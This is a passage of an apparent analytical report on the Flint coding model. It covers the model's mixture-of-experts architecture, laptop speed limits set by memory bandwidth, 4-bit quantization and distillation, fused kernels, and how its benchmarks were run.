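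Hours would be misleading without the amount of computing, because a team with more chips can try more ideas at once and finish sooner. A useful computing figure would separate the final training run from the experiments before it. Suppose two companies each spend $5 million on a final run, but one spends $1 million on experiments and the other $50 million. If the second company's model is better, that might be due more to its budget than to its research system. Recursive's $410 million agreement with Amazon covers several years and doesn't show what Flint cost.

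Recursive's account of the build doesn't give the number of experiments the system ran for Flint, or the number of designs it tried in the architecture search. The number of experiments would show how efficiently the system used its budget, since finding a good design in 40 attempts suggests better judgement than finding it in 40,000 attempts of similar size. The account also doesn't list the ideas that failed. Such a list would show how often people stepped in to stop a hopeless line of work.

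Recursive also doesn't say, in its account of building Flint, which language models drive the Eureka Machine. The Amazon team identified its own system's controller as Claude Opus 5.5, so readers know that much of that system's skill came from Anthropic. If the Eureka Machine also runs on another company's model, that company deserves part of the credit for Flint, and the Eureka Machine may improve whenever that company releases a new model, whether or not Recursive's own research has improved.

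The most informative evidence would be a second build without the Eureka Machine. Two teams of equal size and experience would get the same computing budget, starting software and deadline, but only one could use the system. The other should still have ordinary coding agents, since engineers in 2026 don't normally write all their code by hand. A separate group would then score both models on tests that neither team had seen. This would still leave some doubt, because one team might simply have had a better idea. Repeating the exercise several times would reduce that doubt but would be very expensive.

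Recursive could test single stages far more cheaply. For example, to test the choice of training data, the stage it has disclosed least about, it could give a few engineers with ordinary coding agents a week to choose data for a small model, give the Eureka Machine the same time and chips, and repeat the test with other engineers. So far, Recursive cites "under four months" as a sign of how much its system helped, but gives no estimate of how long the same team would have taken without it.

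## Flint's design: a mixture of experts sized for a laptop

Outsiders know more about Flint's architecture than about any other part of the build. Flint is a mixture of experts, which means it contains thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, and uses a few hundred of them for each token. Whether it fits on a laptop depends on its total of 40 billion parameters, and its speed depends mostly on the 2.5 billion it uses for each token.

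### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. It then sends each token's list through a feed-forward network, which multiplies the list by large tables of parameters. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, and a router chooses which of them each token goes through.

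The router holds a row of learned numbers for each expert. It multiplies the token's list by each row, which gives every expert a score for that token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. The layer multiplies each one's output by a weight based on its score and adds up the results. Flint's layers also have a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of the scores, so the other experts don't each have to learn what nearly all tokens need. A common version of the formula is:

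output = S(x) + Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(x), where wᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Here x is the token's list, S is the shared expert, Eᵢ is expert i, and sᵢ is that expert's score, converted to a positive number. Both sums cover only the experts that run.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. For the token "York", the router gives the experts scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so experts 1 and 3 run. Dividing each of their scores by the sum of the two, 0.8, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 3 outputs (0, 8), the weighted sum is (3, 2). If the shared expert outputs (1, 1), the layer's output is (4, 3), which the model adds to the token's list before the next layer. Experts 2 and 4 don't run for "York", but they have to stay available because they may run for the next token.

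Despite their name, the experts seldom specialize in subjects such as Python or databases. Nobody assigns them topics, and the router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer. The router is trained along with the experts, and those it chooses often get more practice, which makes it more likely to choose them again. A few experts could end up handling almost every token while the rest learn nothing, so developers add a balancing rule to spread the tokens out.

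The idea of a network that chooses among experts dates from the early 1990s. For the sparse form, in which most experts stay idle, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. The details still vary between models. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open model that runs 8 of 384 experts in each layer, plus two shared ones, with routing weights that add up to 2.5 instead of 1.

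### Flint's dimensions

In each of Flint's mixture-of-experts layers, a router picks six of 256 experts to run for each token, along with a shared expert that always runs. There are nearly 370 billion possible sets of six in each layer.

Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026) gives further dimensions for Flint 1.1, an updated version. Its total size and expert counts match those 杨 reported for the October release, so the two versions probably share the rest of the layout. Flint 1.1 has 49 layers, 47 with experts and two dense, and a vocabulary of 150,144 tokens. It has about 2.5 billion active parameters, or 2.2 billion without the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

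These figures also give a rough estimate of the model's width, the length of each token's list of numbers. The output layer has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is as long as that list. Dividing its 0.3 billion parameters by 150,144 rows gives about 2,000, so the width is probably 2,048, a common choice in models of this size. If each expert reduces the 2,048 numbers to 512 and expands them again, it has about 3.1 million parameters, and the 256 experts in each of the 47 layers have 37.8 billion in total. That is 95% of Flint's parameters, which leaves a plausible number for the rest of the model.

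By this estimate, the six chosen experts per layer account for about 0.9 billion of the 2.5 billion active parameters. Most of the rest are in attention, the shared experts and the output layer, which run for every token. Choosing three experts per layer instead of six would therefore cut the active parameters by less than a fifth.

Flint saves computation in attention too. In 35 of its layers, attention uses a sliding window that covers only the current token and the 512 before it. The other 14 layers use full attention, which covers all the text so far. If an agent is editing a file and needs the name of a function defined 3,000 tokens earlier, only the full-attention layers can look it up directly.

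A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, including what it has already written. Recursive lists a maximum context of 512,000 tokens for Flint but recommends staying within 256,000 for the best results. At ten tokens per line, the recommended length would hold more than 25,000 lines of code.

### The speed limit set by memory

A laptop's graphics chip can do trillions of multiplications per second. When it writes text, it usually spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them. The chip has to fetch every active parameter again for each new token, because its fastest built-in storage is far too small to keep them all. This puts a ceiling on the speed:

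tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can fetch from memory per second. Apple (2024) gives 273 gigabytes per second for the M4 Pro. Flint's compressed version stores each parameter in roughly 4.5 bits, or 0.5625 bytes, so its 2.5 billion active parameters take up 1.41 gigabytes. Bandwidth therefore limits Flint to 273 / 1.41, or about 194 tokens per second.

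| Model | Active parameters | Gigabytes read per token | Limit on an M4 Pro, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 2.5 billion | 1.41 | 194 |
| A mixture of experts with 3 billion active | 3 billion | 1.69 | 162 |
| A dense model with 27 billion | 27 billion | 15.19 | 18 |

The last row fits the existing model described in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B*. A dense model of that size needs less memory than Flint, but its limit is less than a tenth as high because it reads every parameter for every token.

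The limit is proportional to the laptop's memory bandwidth. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists 153 gigabytes per second for the basic M5 chip and 307 for the M5 Pro, which would allow about 109 and 218 tokens per second. A buyer who wants Flint to run fast should check memory bandwidth as well as capacity.

Reducing active parameters from 3 billion to 2.5 billion raises the limit on speed by 20%. Recursive reports that Flint runs up to twice as fast as comparable models, so the smaller active count can explain only part of a lead that large.

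The idle experts don't slow the model down, but they take up memory. At 4.5 bits each, 39.8 billion parameters fill about 22 gigabytes. At 16 bits, which is common in training, they would fill about 80 gigabytes, more than the 64 that an M4 Pro can have. Storing the less-used experts outside memory can make room for a larger model. *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* (Ziadé, 2026) describes running a much larger mixture of experts by reading experts from the laptop's drive as the model needs them. Drives are much slower than memory, so Flint's designers had good reason to choose a size that fits entirely in memory.

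The formula leaves out several things, the most important for a coding agent being the memory used to store earlier text. For each earlier token, attention stores a value and a key, which is a list of numbers that helps determine the token's weight. Flint stores four keys and four values per token in each full-attention layer. Each has 128 numbers, for a total of 1,024. At two bytes per number, the 14 full-attention layers need about 29 kilobytes per token.

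Reading keys and values hardly slows the model on a short question, but an agent's context grows with every file it opens. At about 48,000 tokens, the chip reads as many bytes of keys and values as of parameters, and the limit falls from 194 tokens per second to 97. At 131,000 tokens, it is about 52. Without sliding windows, all 49 layers would use full attention, and the limit at that length would be about 19. Storing keys and values with fewer bits would raise all of these long-text limits.

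The ceiling also assumes that the model writes one token per pass through its parameters. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained to predict several tokens at once, which can produce more than one token per pass. The formula also doesn't apply to reading a prompt. The chip then processes many tokens together and can use each parameter it fetches for all the tokens that need it, so arithmetic often becomes the bottleneck.

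### The architecture search

The Eureka Machine's search for a faster design began with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, and led to Flint's 40 billion total and 2.5 billion active.

Such a search has to balance speed, memory and skill. With the estimated dimensions above, running eight experts per layer instead of six would add about 0.3 billion active parameters and lower the speed limit from 194 to about 174. Doubling the number of experts to 512 but still running six would barely affect the limit, but the model would fill about 44 gigabytes and no longer fit comfortably on a 48-gigabyte laptop. Wider experts would make the model slower and larger.

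At 4.5 bits per parameter, Flint needs almost 3 gigabytes more memory than the baseline. This is sensible for a laptop with memory to spare, because the extra parameters can store more learned patterns, which might make up for using fewer parameters on each token.

Other developers had made similar trade-offs. Liquid AI's *LFM2-24B-A2B* describes a model with 24 billion parameters, 2.3 billion of them active. Liquid AI built it from a smaller model by increasing the number of layers from 24 to 40 and the number of experts per layer from 32 to 64. To stay within its limit on active parameters, it kept the number of chosen experts at four and made each expert slightly narrower. The underlying design came from a "hardware-in-the-loop" search, which tests candidate designs on real devices.

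A research system can time hundreds of designs without training any of them, because a model with random parameters runs at nearly the same speed as a trained model of the same shape. Testing coding skill does require training the model, and fully training every candidate would be far too expensive, which is presumably why the choice of design rested on a projection.

Developers usually make such projections from small trial runs. They train reduced versions of each design with different amounts of computing, measure the error on unseen text and extend the trend. Suppose two designs give these results:

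| Computing used | Error of design A | Error of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, measured | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10 units, measured | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| 100 units, projected | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 1,000 units, projected | 2.40 | 2.35 |

Design A does better in both small trials, but B improves faster and should overtake it in a full run of 1,000 units. A developer who relied only on the trial results would choose the wrong design.

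The projection is fragile, however. If chance had made B's second result 2.87 instead of 2.85, the same method would put B at 2.41 in the full run, and A would win. Repeating the trials reduces the effect of chance but takes more computing. The trend may also bend at larger sizes, as it might for June's hashed tables, and repeating the small runs would not reveal that.

Training settings can also distort the comparison. Dial gives a formula, fitted for Marin, for how far an optimizer should adjust the parameters at each step. Under this formula, a run with ten times as much text needs steps about 45% as large, all else being equal. If a team tunes the step size for one design and reuses it for another, the second may look worse than it is.

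Error on ordinary text is only a stand-in for coding skill. A tiny model trained for a few hours will fix almost none of the bugs in a serious benchmark, so its score there can't show whether the design is good. Lower error on code usually goes with better programming, but doesn't guarantee that the model will recover from a failed test or keep track of a long task.

Recursive's launch post contains no trial results, so readers can't tell how far the projection extended or how close the runner-up came. Flint's coding scores show that the chosen design works, but not that it beats the baseline, because the data and training methods also affect the scores. To test that, Recursive would have to train the 35-billion-parameter baseline in full on the same data, and it hasn't reported doing so.

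### How much of the design was new

Recursive doesn't name its baseline, but models of about that size were already common. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, as does Cohere's coding model North Mini Code, according to its page on Ollama. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* describes the closest match, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with exactly 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active. The model directory ApX dates the Qwen 3.5 family to February 2026, eight months before Flint. Other developers had built on this model, and Hugging Face's *Ornith 1.0 35B MXFP4* describes a version with further training for coding agents. Alibaba kept the size for the next generation, and Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) lists a Qwen4-35B-A3B in December.

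| | Flint | Qwen3.5 35B A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 39.8 billion | 35 billion |
| Active parameters | about 2.5 billion | 3 billion |
| Layers | 49 | 40 |
| Experts to choose from, per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Chosen experts, per layer | 6 | 8 |
| Shared experts, per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Width | about 2,048 (estimate) | 2,048 |
| Width inside each expert | about 512 (estimate) | 512 |
| Full-attention layers | 14 | 10 |
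| Other attention layers | 35 with a sliding window | 30 with linear attention |
| Vocabulary | 150,144 | 248,320 |

The resemblance suggests that the search began close to a layout that another company had already shown to work. It doesn't mean that Recursive copied Qwen's parameters. The two models have different layers and vocabularies, and Recursive wrote that it built Flint from scratch.

If the baseline did look like Qwen3.5, Flint has more total parameters because its seven extra layers of experts add 5.6 billion. It has fewer active parameters partly because it chooses six experts instead of eight, though this saves only about 0.1 billion overall because the extra layers offset some of the reduction. The smaller vocabulary saves about 0.2 billion more by shrinking the output layer. A smaller vocabulary usually breaks text into more tokens, particularly in languages it covers poorly,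 but this matters less for a model that mostly writes code. Recursive may have chosen the vocabulary before the search, in which case the Eureka Machine made a different set of changes from these.

Flint's attention differs more from Qwen's. Most of Qwen's layers use linear attention, which condenses earlier text into a summary of fixed size instead of storing every token's key and value. Flint has 2.5 sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. Sliding windows were a familiar alternative to linear attention. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a ratio of three to one, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a ratio of five to one and a window of only 128 tokens.

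The choice is a disadvantage in long sessions. Flint stores about 29 kilobytes of keys and values per token, while Qwen3.5 35B A3B stores about 20. With the same bits per parameter, Flint has the higher speed limit for short texts, but its limit drops below Qwen's somewhere between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens. A search based only on active parameters would miss this crossover. Flint could still be faster in practice, since programs run below these limits and Recursive put a lot of work into its software.

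Flint's main ingredients were therefore all public before its release, and the way it combines them looks like careful tuning. That makes the architecture weak evidence that the Eureka Machine can invent new kinds of models. The system isn't a worse designer than a human team for this reason, since most models that people design also combine known parts. A search that started from an ordinary dense model, like the plain-program run on NanoChat, would show how much of the layout the system could find without Recursive's choice of starting point.

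## How Flint was compressed and made fast

At 16 bits per parameter, Flint doesn't fit in the memory of the MacBook that Recursive used in its speed tests. After training, the company compressed it to less than a third of that size. Compression also makes Flint faster, because how quickly a laptop generates text depends mostly on how many bytes it fetches from memory for each token.

### Storing a parameter in four bits

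Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest value from a short list. Flint's compressed version uses NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia whose list contains 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or a minus sign. Most parameters in a language model are much smaller than 0.5 and would all round to zero, so the format groups them into blocks of 16 and stores a number called the scale for each block. The program multiplies the block's 4-bit values by the scale to approximate the original parameters.

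Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.60. A scale of 0.1 puts it at 6, the top of the list, and four of the block's parameters come out as follows:

| Original parameter | Divided by the scale | Nearest value on the list | Restored parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| −0.23 | −2.3 | −2 | −0.20 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If the block also contained a parameter of 6.0, the scale would have to be 1, and the last three parameters would become zero. One unusually large parameter can spoil the accuracy of its whole block, which is a good reason to keep blocks small.

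Each scale takes 8 bits, so a block needs 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 per parameter. Flint's 39.8 billion parameters therefore take 22.4 gigabytes instead of 79.6, a reduction of 72%. According to Constantin, Socher wrote on X that the low-bit work had shrunk the model by 71%. He may have rounded down, or a few parts of the model may still use more bits. For example, the reduction would be 71.3% if the table that turns each incoming token into a list of numbers stayed at 16 bits.

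The compressed model takes up almost all the memory of a 24-gigabyte laptop. A 32-gigabyte laptop can run it, with about 10 gigabytes left for the operating system, other software and the keys and values that attention stores for earlier text. Those keys and values take 29 kilobytes per token, so a context of 256,000 tokens would use more than 7 of the 10 gigabytes. Anyone who plans long agent sessions would do better with 48 gigabytes.

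RTX Spark laptops, which use Nvidia chips, come with up to 128 gigabytes of memory (Rastogi, 2026, *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*). Those with the most memory could hold Flint at 16 bits, but the chip would have to read 5 gigabytes per token instead of 1.4. So even a buyer with plenty of memory has a reason to use the compressed version.

### The output layer

The Eureka Machine's most unusual choice was to store the output layer in 4 bits as well. This last layer scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the model's final list of numbers by that token's row of parameters. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next.

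With 150,144 rows of about 2,048 numbers each, the layer has about 307 million parameters. That is only 12% of Flint's 2.5 billion active parameters, but if the layer stays at 16 bits while the rest shrinks to 4.5, it accounts for a third of the bytes the chip reads. The effect on the M4 Pro's speed limit, which is memory bandwidth divided by bytes per token, is large:

| Bits per parameter in the output layer | Gigabytes read for the output layer | Gigabytes read in total | Limit on an M4 Pro, tokens per second |
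|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 1.85 | 148 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 177 |
| 4.5 | 0.17 | 1.41 | 194 |

Compressing the layer from 16 bits to 4.5 raises the limit by nearly a third. Stopping at 8 bits, a more cautious choice, gives most of that gain, and going on to 4.5 adds about another 10%.

Developers usually don't compress the output layer. RadixArk (2026) applied NVFP4 to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another mixture of experts, but only to the experts that the router chooses among. In *Ling 3.0 flash NVFP4*, olka-fi did the same with a different model and left "everything quality-sensitive" at 16 bits. The experts made up about 95% of that model's parameters, and probably make up a similar share of Flint's, so compressing the rest would have made the file only slightly smaller. But it would have made a much bigger difference to speed, because the model uses the whole output layer for every token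 and only a few of the experts.

Caution about the output layer is reasonable because, unlike earlier layers, it has no later layers to partly make up for its rounding errors. For example, if a closing bracket should score 8.1 and a comma 8.0, a rounding error that lowers the bracket's score by 0.2 makes the comma the likelier choice. Such a slip matters much more in code than in an email because it can stop the program from running.

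*Nanbeige4.2-3B-NVFP4A16* (Pečiukonis, 2026) reports that uniform 4-bit compression cut a 3-billion-parameter model's score on 100 school maths problems from 89 to 81. That model passes each token through the same layers repeatedly, which may let rounding errors build up, so the drop is a poor guide to how much accuracy Flint would have lost.

The choice also makes more sense for Flint than for most models. In a dense model with 27 billion parameters and an output layer the same size as Flint's, the chip would read about 15.6 gigabytes per token with that layer at 16 bits and 15.2 gigabytes at 4.5 bits. A saving of 3% wouldn't justify much risk. Recursive says its system went against "common practice", which probably took hold because it suits models that read far more parameters per token.

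### Recovering the lost accuracy

Developers can often recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding by training the model a little further. In quantization-aware training, the training program keeps a precise copy of every parameter. At each step it rounds the copies to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded values, and adjusts the precise copies to reduce the model's error. In the block above, the parameter 0.07 rounds to 0.05. If a larger value would reduce the error, training may raise the precise copy to 0.08, which rounds to 0.1.

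Recursive had a baseline of this kind, and the Eureka Machine added distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Here the teacher was Flint at 16 bits and the student was the compressed Flint.

Suppose that after the word `return` the teacher gives the variable names `total`, `sum` and `result` probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary training text has only one of these names at that point, so it can't show the student that `sum` was a reasonable second choice. The teacher's probabilities do show this. A common measure of the distance between the two models is:

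distance = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the distance in the example is about 0.085, and it would be zero if the teacher's and student's probabilities matched. Training adjusts the student to reduce this distance.

Recursive trained the student on answers the student had written itself. A compressed model makes mistakes that the original rarely makes, such as misspelling a variable's name halfway through a function, and then has to continue from them. Text written by the teacher would contain few of these mistakes, while the student's own answers contain them as often as they will occur in use. The teacher's probabilities then show the student a better way to continue.

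The student wrote the answers before this training began. That saves a lot of time, because a model writes text much more slowly than it processes existing text. But the answers go out of date as the student improves and stops making some of the mistakes in them. The prompts came from what Recursive calls a "self-discovered coreset". A coreset is a small selection that stands in for a much larger collection. Recursive doesn't explain how the system chose it.

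The new method needed nearly half as many training steps as the baseline, but the saving in computing may have been smaller, because the student has to generate its answers in advance and the teacher has to process them. For example, if each step took 50% more computing than a baseline step, halving the number of steps would save only a quarter of the computing.

Recursive says this training brought the compressed model's benchmark scores to within 0.7 points of the original's. On a 500-task benchmark, that is three or four tasks, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Recursive doesn't say in its launch post whether 0.7 is the average loss or the largest on any benchmark. A later comparison in six harnesses, with the 4-bit rounding simulated, showed a loss of 3.4 points. The 0.7-point figure is for the whole compressed model, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the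 4-bit output layer. To find out, someone would have to compress Flint again with that layer at 8 or 16 bits and compare the scores.

### Kernels and the fused program

Compressed parameters save time only if the software handles them well. The M4 chip has no circuits that multiply NVFP4 values, so a kernel must fetch the 4-bit values, convert them inside the chip and then multiply. If it wrote the converted numbers back to memory and fetched them again, it would lose most of the benefit. Nvidia's RTX Spark does have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Rastogi gives their top speed as one petaflop, or a million billion operations per second. That speed helps mainly when the model reads a long prompt.

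Recursive says the Eureka Machine wrote separate kernels for multiplying by low-bit parameters, running the experts, computing attention and reading prompts. For M4 and M5 chips, it also wrote a "megakernel", a single program that does all the computation for a token. The program uses Metal, Apple's system for programming its graphics chips.

An ordinary program runs one kernel after another. Each takes a few microseconds to start, and usually has to wait until every part of the chip has finished the one before. If a program ran ten kernels in each of Flint's 49 layers and lost 4 microseconds on each, the delays would add about 2 milliseconds per token. Flint takes 7.6 milliseconds per token at Recursive's measured speed of 131 tokens per second, so the delays would slow it to about 104 tokens per second. The same delays would slow a dense model with 27 billion parameters by less than 4%,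 because it needs at least 56 milliseconds per token on the same laptop. Like the 4-bit output layer, fusing kernels helps most in a model that reads few parameters per token.

A fused program can also keep the token's numbers in the chip's fast built-in storage between operations, and start fetching the next layer's attention parameters before the current layer is finished. It can't fetch the experts early, because the router has to score them before it can select which ones to use.

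However, a megakernel fits only one model design. Recursive's free inference engine, rec, which loads and runs Flint, targets only three chips, the M4 Pro, M5 Pro and M5 Max. Someone who trains Flint further on their own code keeps the same design and should still be able to use the megakernel, but someone who switches to a Qwen model would need another program.

Other developers had already published megakernels. *OS Megakernel that match M5 Max Tok/w at 2x the Throughput* (GreenGames, 2026) presented one in April for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. On a 2020 Nvidia gaming card, it generated tokens 1.55 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models at home. basecompute's *BaseRT* describes an engine written directly in Metal that is up to 1.56 times as fast as llama.cpp on M3 and M4 Pro chips.

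These results show roughly how much specialists can gain by writing software for particular hardware, which helps in judging Nvidia's report that Recursive's code made Flint 55% faster on RTX Spark machines. The figures are close partly by luck, since the models and chips differ and Constantin doesn't say what software Nvidia used for comparison. Still, a 55% gain looks like the work of a good kernel engineer and seems well within what other developers have managed. If the Eureka Machine wrote the code with little help, that is a considerable engineering achievement, but it doesn't suggest methods beyond those people already use.

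### How fast Flint runs

Recursive measured 131.22 tokens per second on an M4 Pro MacBook and 155.82 on an RTX Spark, according to 杨. The MacBook's memory bandwidth allows 194 tokens per second, so the measured speed is 68% of the limit, which is high but believable. This speed also suggests that Recursive compressed most of the attention parameters to about 4 bits. If attention and the shared experts still took 8 bits per parameter, the limit would be about 133 tokens per second, and hardly any program runs as close to its limit as the measured speed would be.

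Recursive's headline speeds apply to short contexts and measure only how fast Flint writes tokens. Its chart of longer sessions averages the speed over 128,000 tokens and also excludes the time spent reading prompts. For a coding agent, that time can matter more than writing speed. Suppose an agent opens a file of 20,000 tokens and writes a change of 500 tokens. At 131 tokens per second, writing the change takes about 4 seconds. If the laptop reads 1,000 tokens per second, reading the file takes 20 seconds. Doubling the writing speed would then shorten the job from 24 seconds to 22.

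Nvidia has published a speed of 220 tokens per second for Flint, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026), a Hungarian report on an Nvidia event in Berlin. That is 41% above Recursive's figure, but the article doesn't specify the machine or the test conditions. Newer Nvidia software might explain the difference, since Nvidia announced a 40% gain in AI speed on its own systems at the same event. A machine with faster memory could also explain it.

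Most speeds measured outside Recursive are for rival models. In *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra*, Wiggers (2026) timed short coding answers on an RTX Spark laptop. *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Nvidia's results for one of its own models on a small desktop, with and without a feature called DSpark. *Mac and MacBook local AI* (RigBase, 2026) collects results that Mac owners uploaded.

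| Model | Machine | Software or setting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | M4 Pro MacBook | Recursive's engine | 131 |
| Flint | RTX Spark | Recursive's optimized software | 156 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | RTX Spark laptop | Ollama | 91 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | DGX Spark | DSpark off, short coding problems | 73 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | DGX Spark | DSpark on, short coding problems | 127 |
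| Qwen4 35B-A3B | Apple M5 Max | Speculative decoding | 167 |

Flint is 1.7 times as fast as Qwen3-Coder on the same kind of laptop. Qwen3-Coder has about 3.3 billion active parameters, which accounts for a factor of 1.3, and differences in compression and software account for the remaining 1.3. On the RTX Spark, Flint is more than twice as fast as Nemotron with Nemotron's DSpark setting off, but only 1.2 times as fast with it on. DSpark raised Nemotron's speed by 73% on the coding problems and by 45% to 48% on two more general tests.

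The Qwen4 result depends on speculative decoding, in which a small helper predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the chip generates several tokens each time it reads the shared parameters. With this technique, olka-fi's compressed Ling model produced an average of 2.7 tokens per pass. Speed rises by less than 2.7 times in a mixture of experts, because different tokens use different experts and the chip has to read all of those experts. Flint's speed on the M4 Pro is impressive next to Qwen4's on the M5 Max, which has much faster memory. But Qwen4 came out on 4 December, the same day RigBase updated its page, and its users may well find faster settings.

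Recursive's claim that Flint is "up to twice as fast as comparable models" therefore depends on how the rivals were set up. A model with the dimensions of Qwen3.5 35B A3B has a limit of about 113 tokens per second on an M4 Pro if its large output layer stays at 16 bits and the rest is compressed to 4.5. Flint's limit of 194 is 72% higher. Compressing the rival's output layer too raises its limit to 162 and cuts Flint's lead to 20%. The rival's users could make that change themselves, at some risk to accuracy. Rival software also improves quickly. Nvidia reported that new compressed files and kernels for Qwen 3.6 35B ran 2.6 times as fast on a DGX Spark as the earlier NVFP4 files, a bigger gain than the lead Recursive claims for Flint.

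### Flint in llama.cpp

Many people will run Flint in llama.cpp, or in a program built on it, instead of Recursive's own engine. Local Model Watch lists three llama.cpp versions of Flint 1.1, the December update. The smallest, Q4_K_M, averages 4.71 bits per parameter and takes up 23.4 gigabytes, about 5% more than Flint at 4.5 bits throughout. It should fit in 32 gigabytes, including working space.

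The small difference in size hides a large difference in speed. Q4_K_M stores the experts in about 4.5 bits but uses an 8-bit format, about 8.5 bits per parameter with scales, for attention, the shared experts and other small parts. Together they are only about 5% of the model's parameters but nearly two-thirds of those it uses for each token. Assuming that the output layer is among them, the speed limits on an M4 Pro are roughly as follows:

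| Version | Size in gigabytes | Gigabytes read per token | Limit on an M4 Pro, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79.6 | 5.0 | too large to fit |
| Q8_0 (8.5 bits throughout) | 42.3 | 2.7 | 103 |
| Q4_K_M | 23.4 | 2.2 | 123 |
| NVFP4 (4.5 bits throughout) | 22.4 | 1.4 | 194 |

By this estimate, the Q4_K_M file can't match Recursive's 131 tokens per second on an M4 Pro, even with perfect kernels, unless the software produces several tokens per pass. Local Model Watch notes that this release lacks the extra files needed to do that. The Q4_K_M file is slower, but it keeps more precision in the parts of the model used for every token.

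## How well Flint codes: company tests, outside tests and version 1.1

Recursive says Flint leads all mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on agentic coding benchmarks, and rivals the best dense models of 25 to 40 billion. The most striking score is 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2, which 杨 reported two days after the release. Recursive ran these tests itself. There are fewer outside tests, and their results are less favorable.

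### What the six benchmarks ask

SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real Python projects. Each task gives the model a project's code from before the maintainers fixed a bug, along with a description of the bug. The model has to change the code so that the maintainers' tests for the fix pass, without breaking anything that worked before. It doesn't see those tests. If a calendar library crashes on 29 February 2024, for example, the hidden tests might also check that 2100 is not a leap year, and a model that repaired only the reported date would fail.

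SWE-Bench Pro works the same way but has harder tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues designed it to reflect the complex problems that programmers face at large companies (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale Labs, which made the benchmark, counts 1,865 tasks in all, including 276 from code that startups keep private. Recursive used version 2 and doesn't explain in its launch post what changed.

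Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests models on jobs done by typing commands, such as getting an old program to compile or recovering data from a damaged file. The model can use any approach, and a script checks the result. LiveCodeBench v6 uses short puzzles from programming contests. In Recursive's test, the model had to write the whole program in one reply, without running it first.

The other two benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, test whether a model follows instructions exactly. IFEval uses rules that a simple program can check, such as "use no commas". Developers can train a model on such rules, so IFBench uses less familiar ones. Coding agents also need to follow instructions, such as a request to leave a certain file alone, but neither benchmark tests this directly.

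Recursive's overview chart averages the six scores, so instruction-following makes up a third of the result. According to 杨, Flint had the highest IFBench score of the models compared. A rival that scored six points lower on IFBench and the same on the other five tests would average one point lower overall without being any worse at programming.

### How Recursive ran the tests

For the two SWE-Bench tests, Recursive ran Flint without internet access in mini-swe-agent, a harness that lets the model type commands and offers little else. The maintainers of SWE-bench say they make only general repairs to the harness and don't tune it for higher scores, so Flint's results probably owe little to clever tools. The real fixes are public, so a model with internet access could download a later version of the project and copy the answer.

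Flint could use the internet on Terminal-Bench, but Recursive counted a solution as a failure if the model had looked it up. This rule works only if the testers notice every lookup, and the launch post doesn't describe how they checked for lookups.

These precautions don't stop a model from reproducing answers from its training data. Local Model Watch gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Flint 1.1, the December update. OpenAI published SWE-Bench Verified in August 2024, the original SWE-Bench Pro came out in September 2025, and the newest puzzles in LiveCodeBench v6 date from spring 2025. Flint's training data could therefore include solutions to all three. Scale Labs took its public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. It hoped the licences would deter AI companies from training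 on those projects. Recursive didn't state in its launch post whether it had left them out.

The scores are pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over five attempts. A task that Flint solved in two of the five counts as 0.4 of a task. This is a fair measure for someone who plans to ask once, and much stricter than counting a task as solved if any attempt worked.

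Flint had up to five hours for each agentic task, enough for more than two million tokens at 131 tokens per second. Few users would wait that long for one bug fix, and the scores don't show how often Flint finishes within ten minutes.

### Flint beside its rivals

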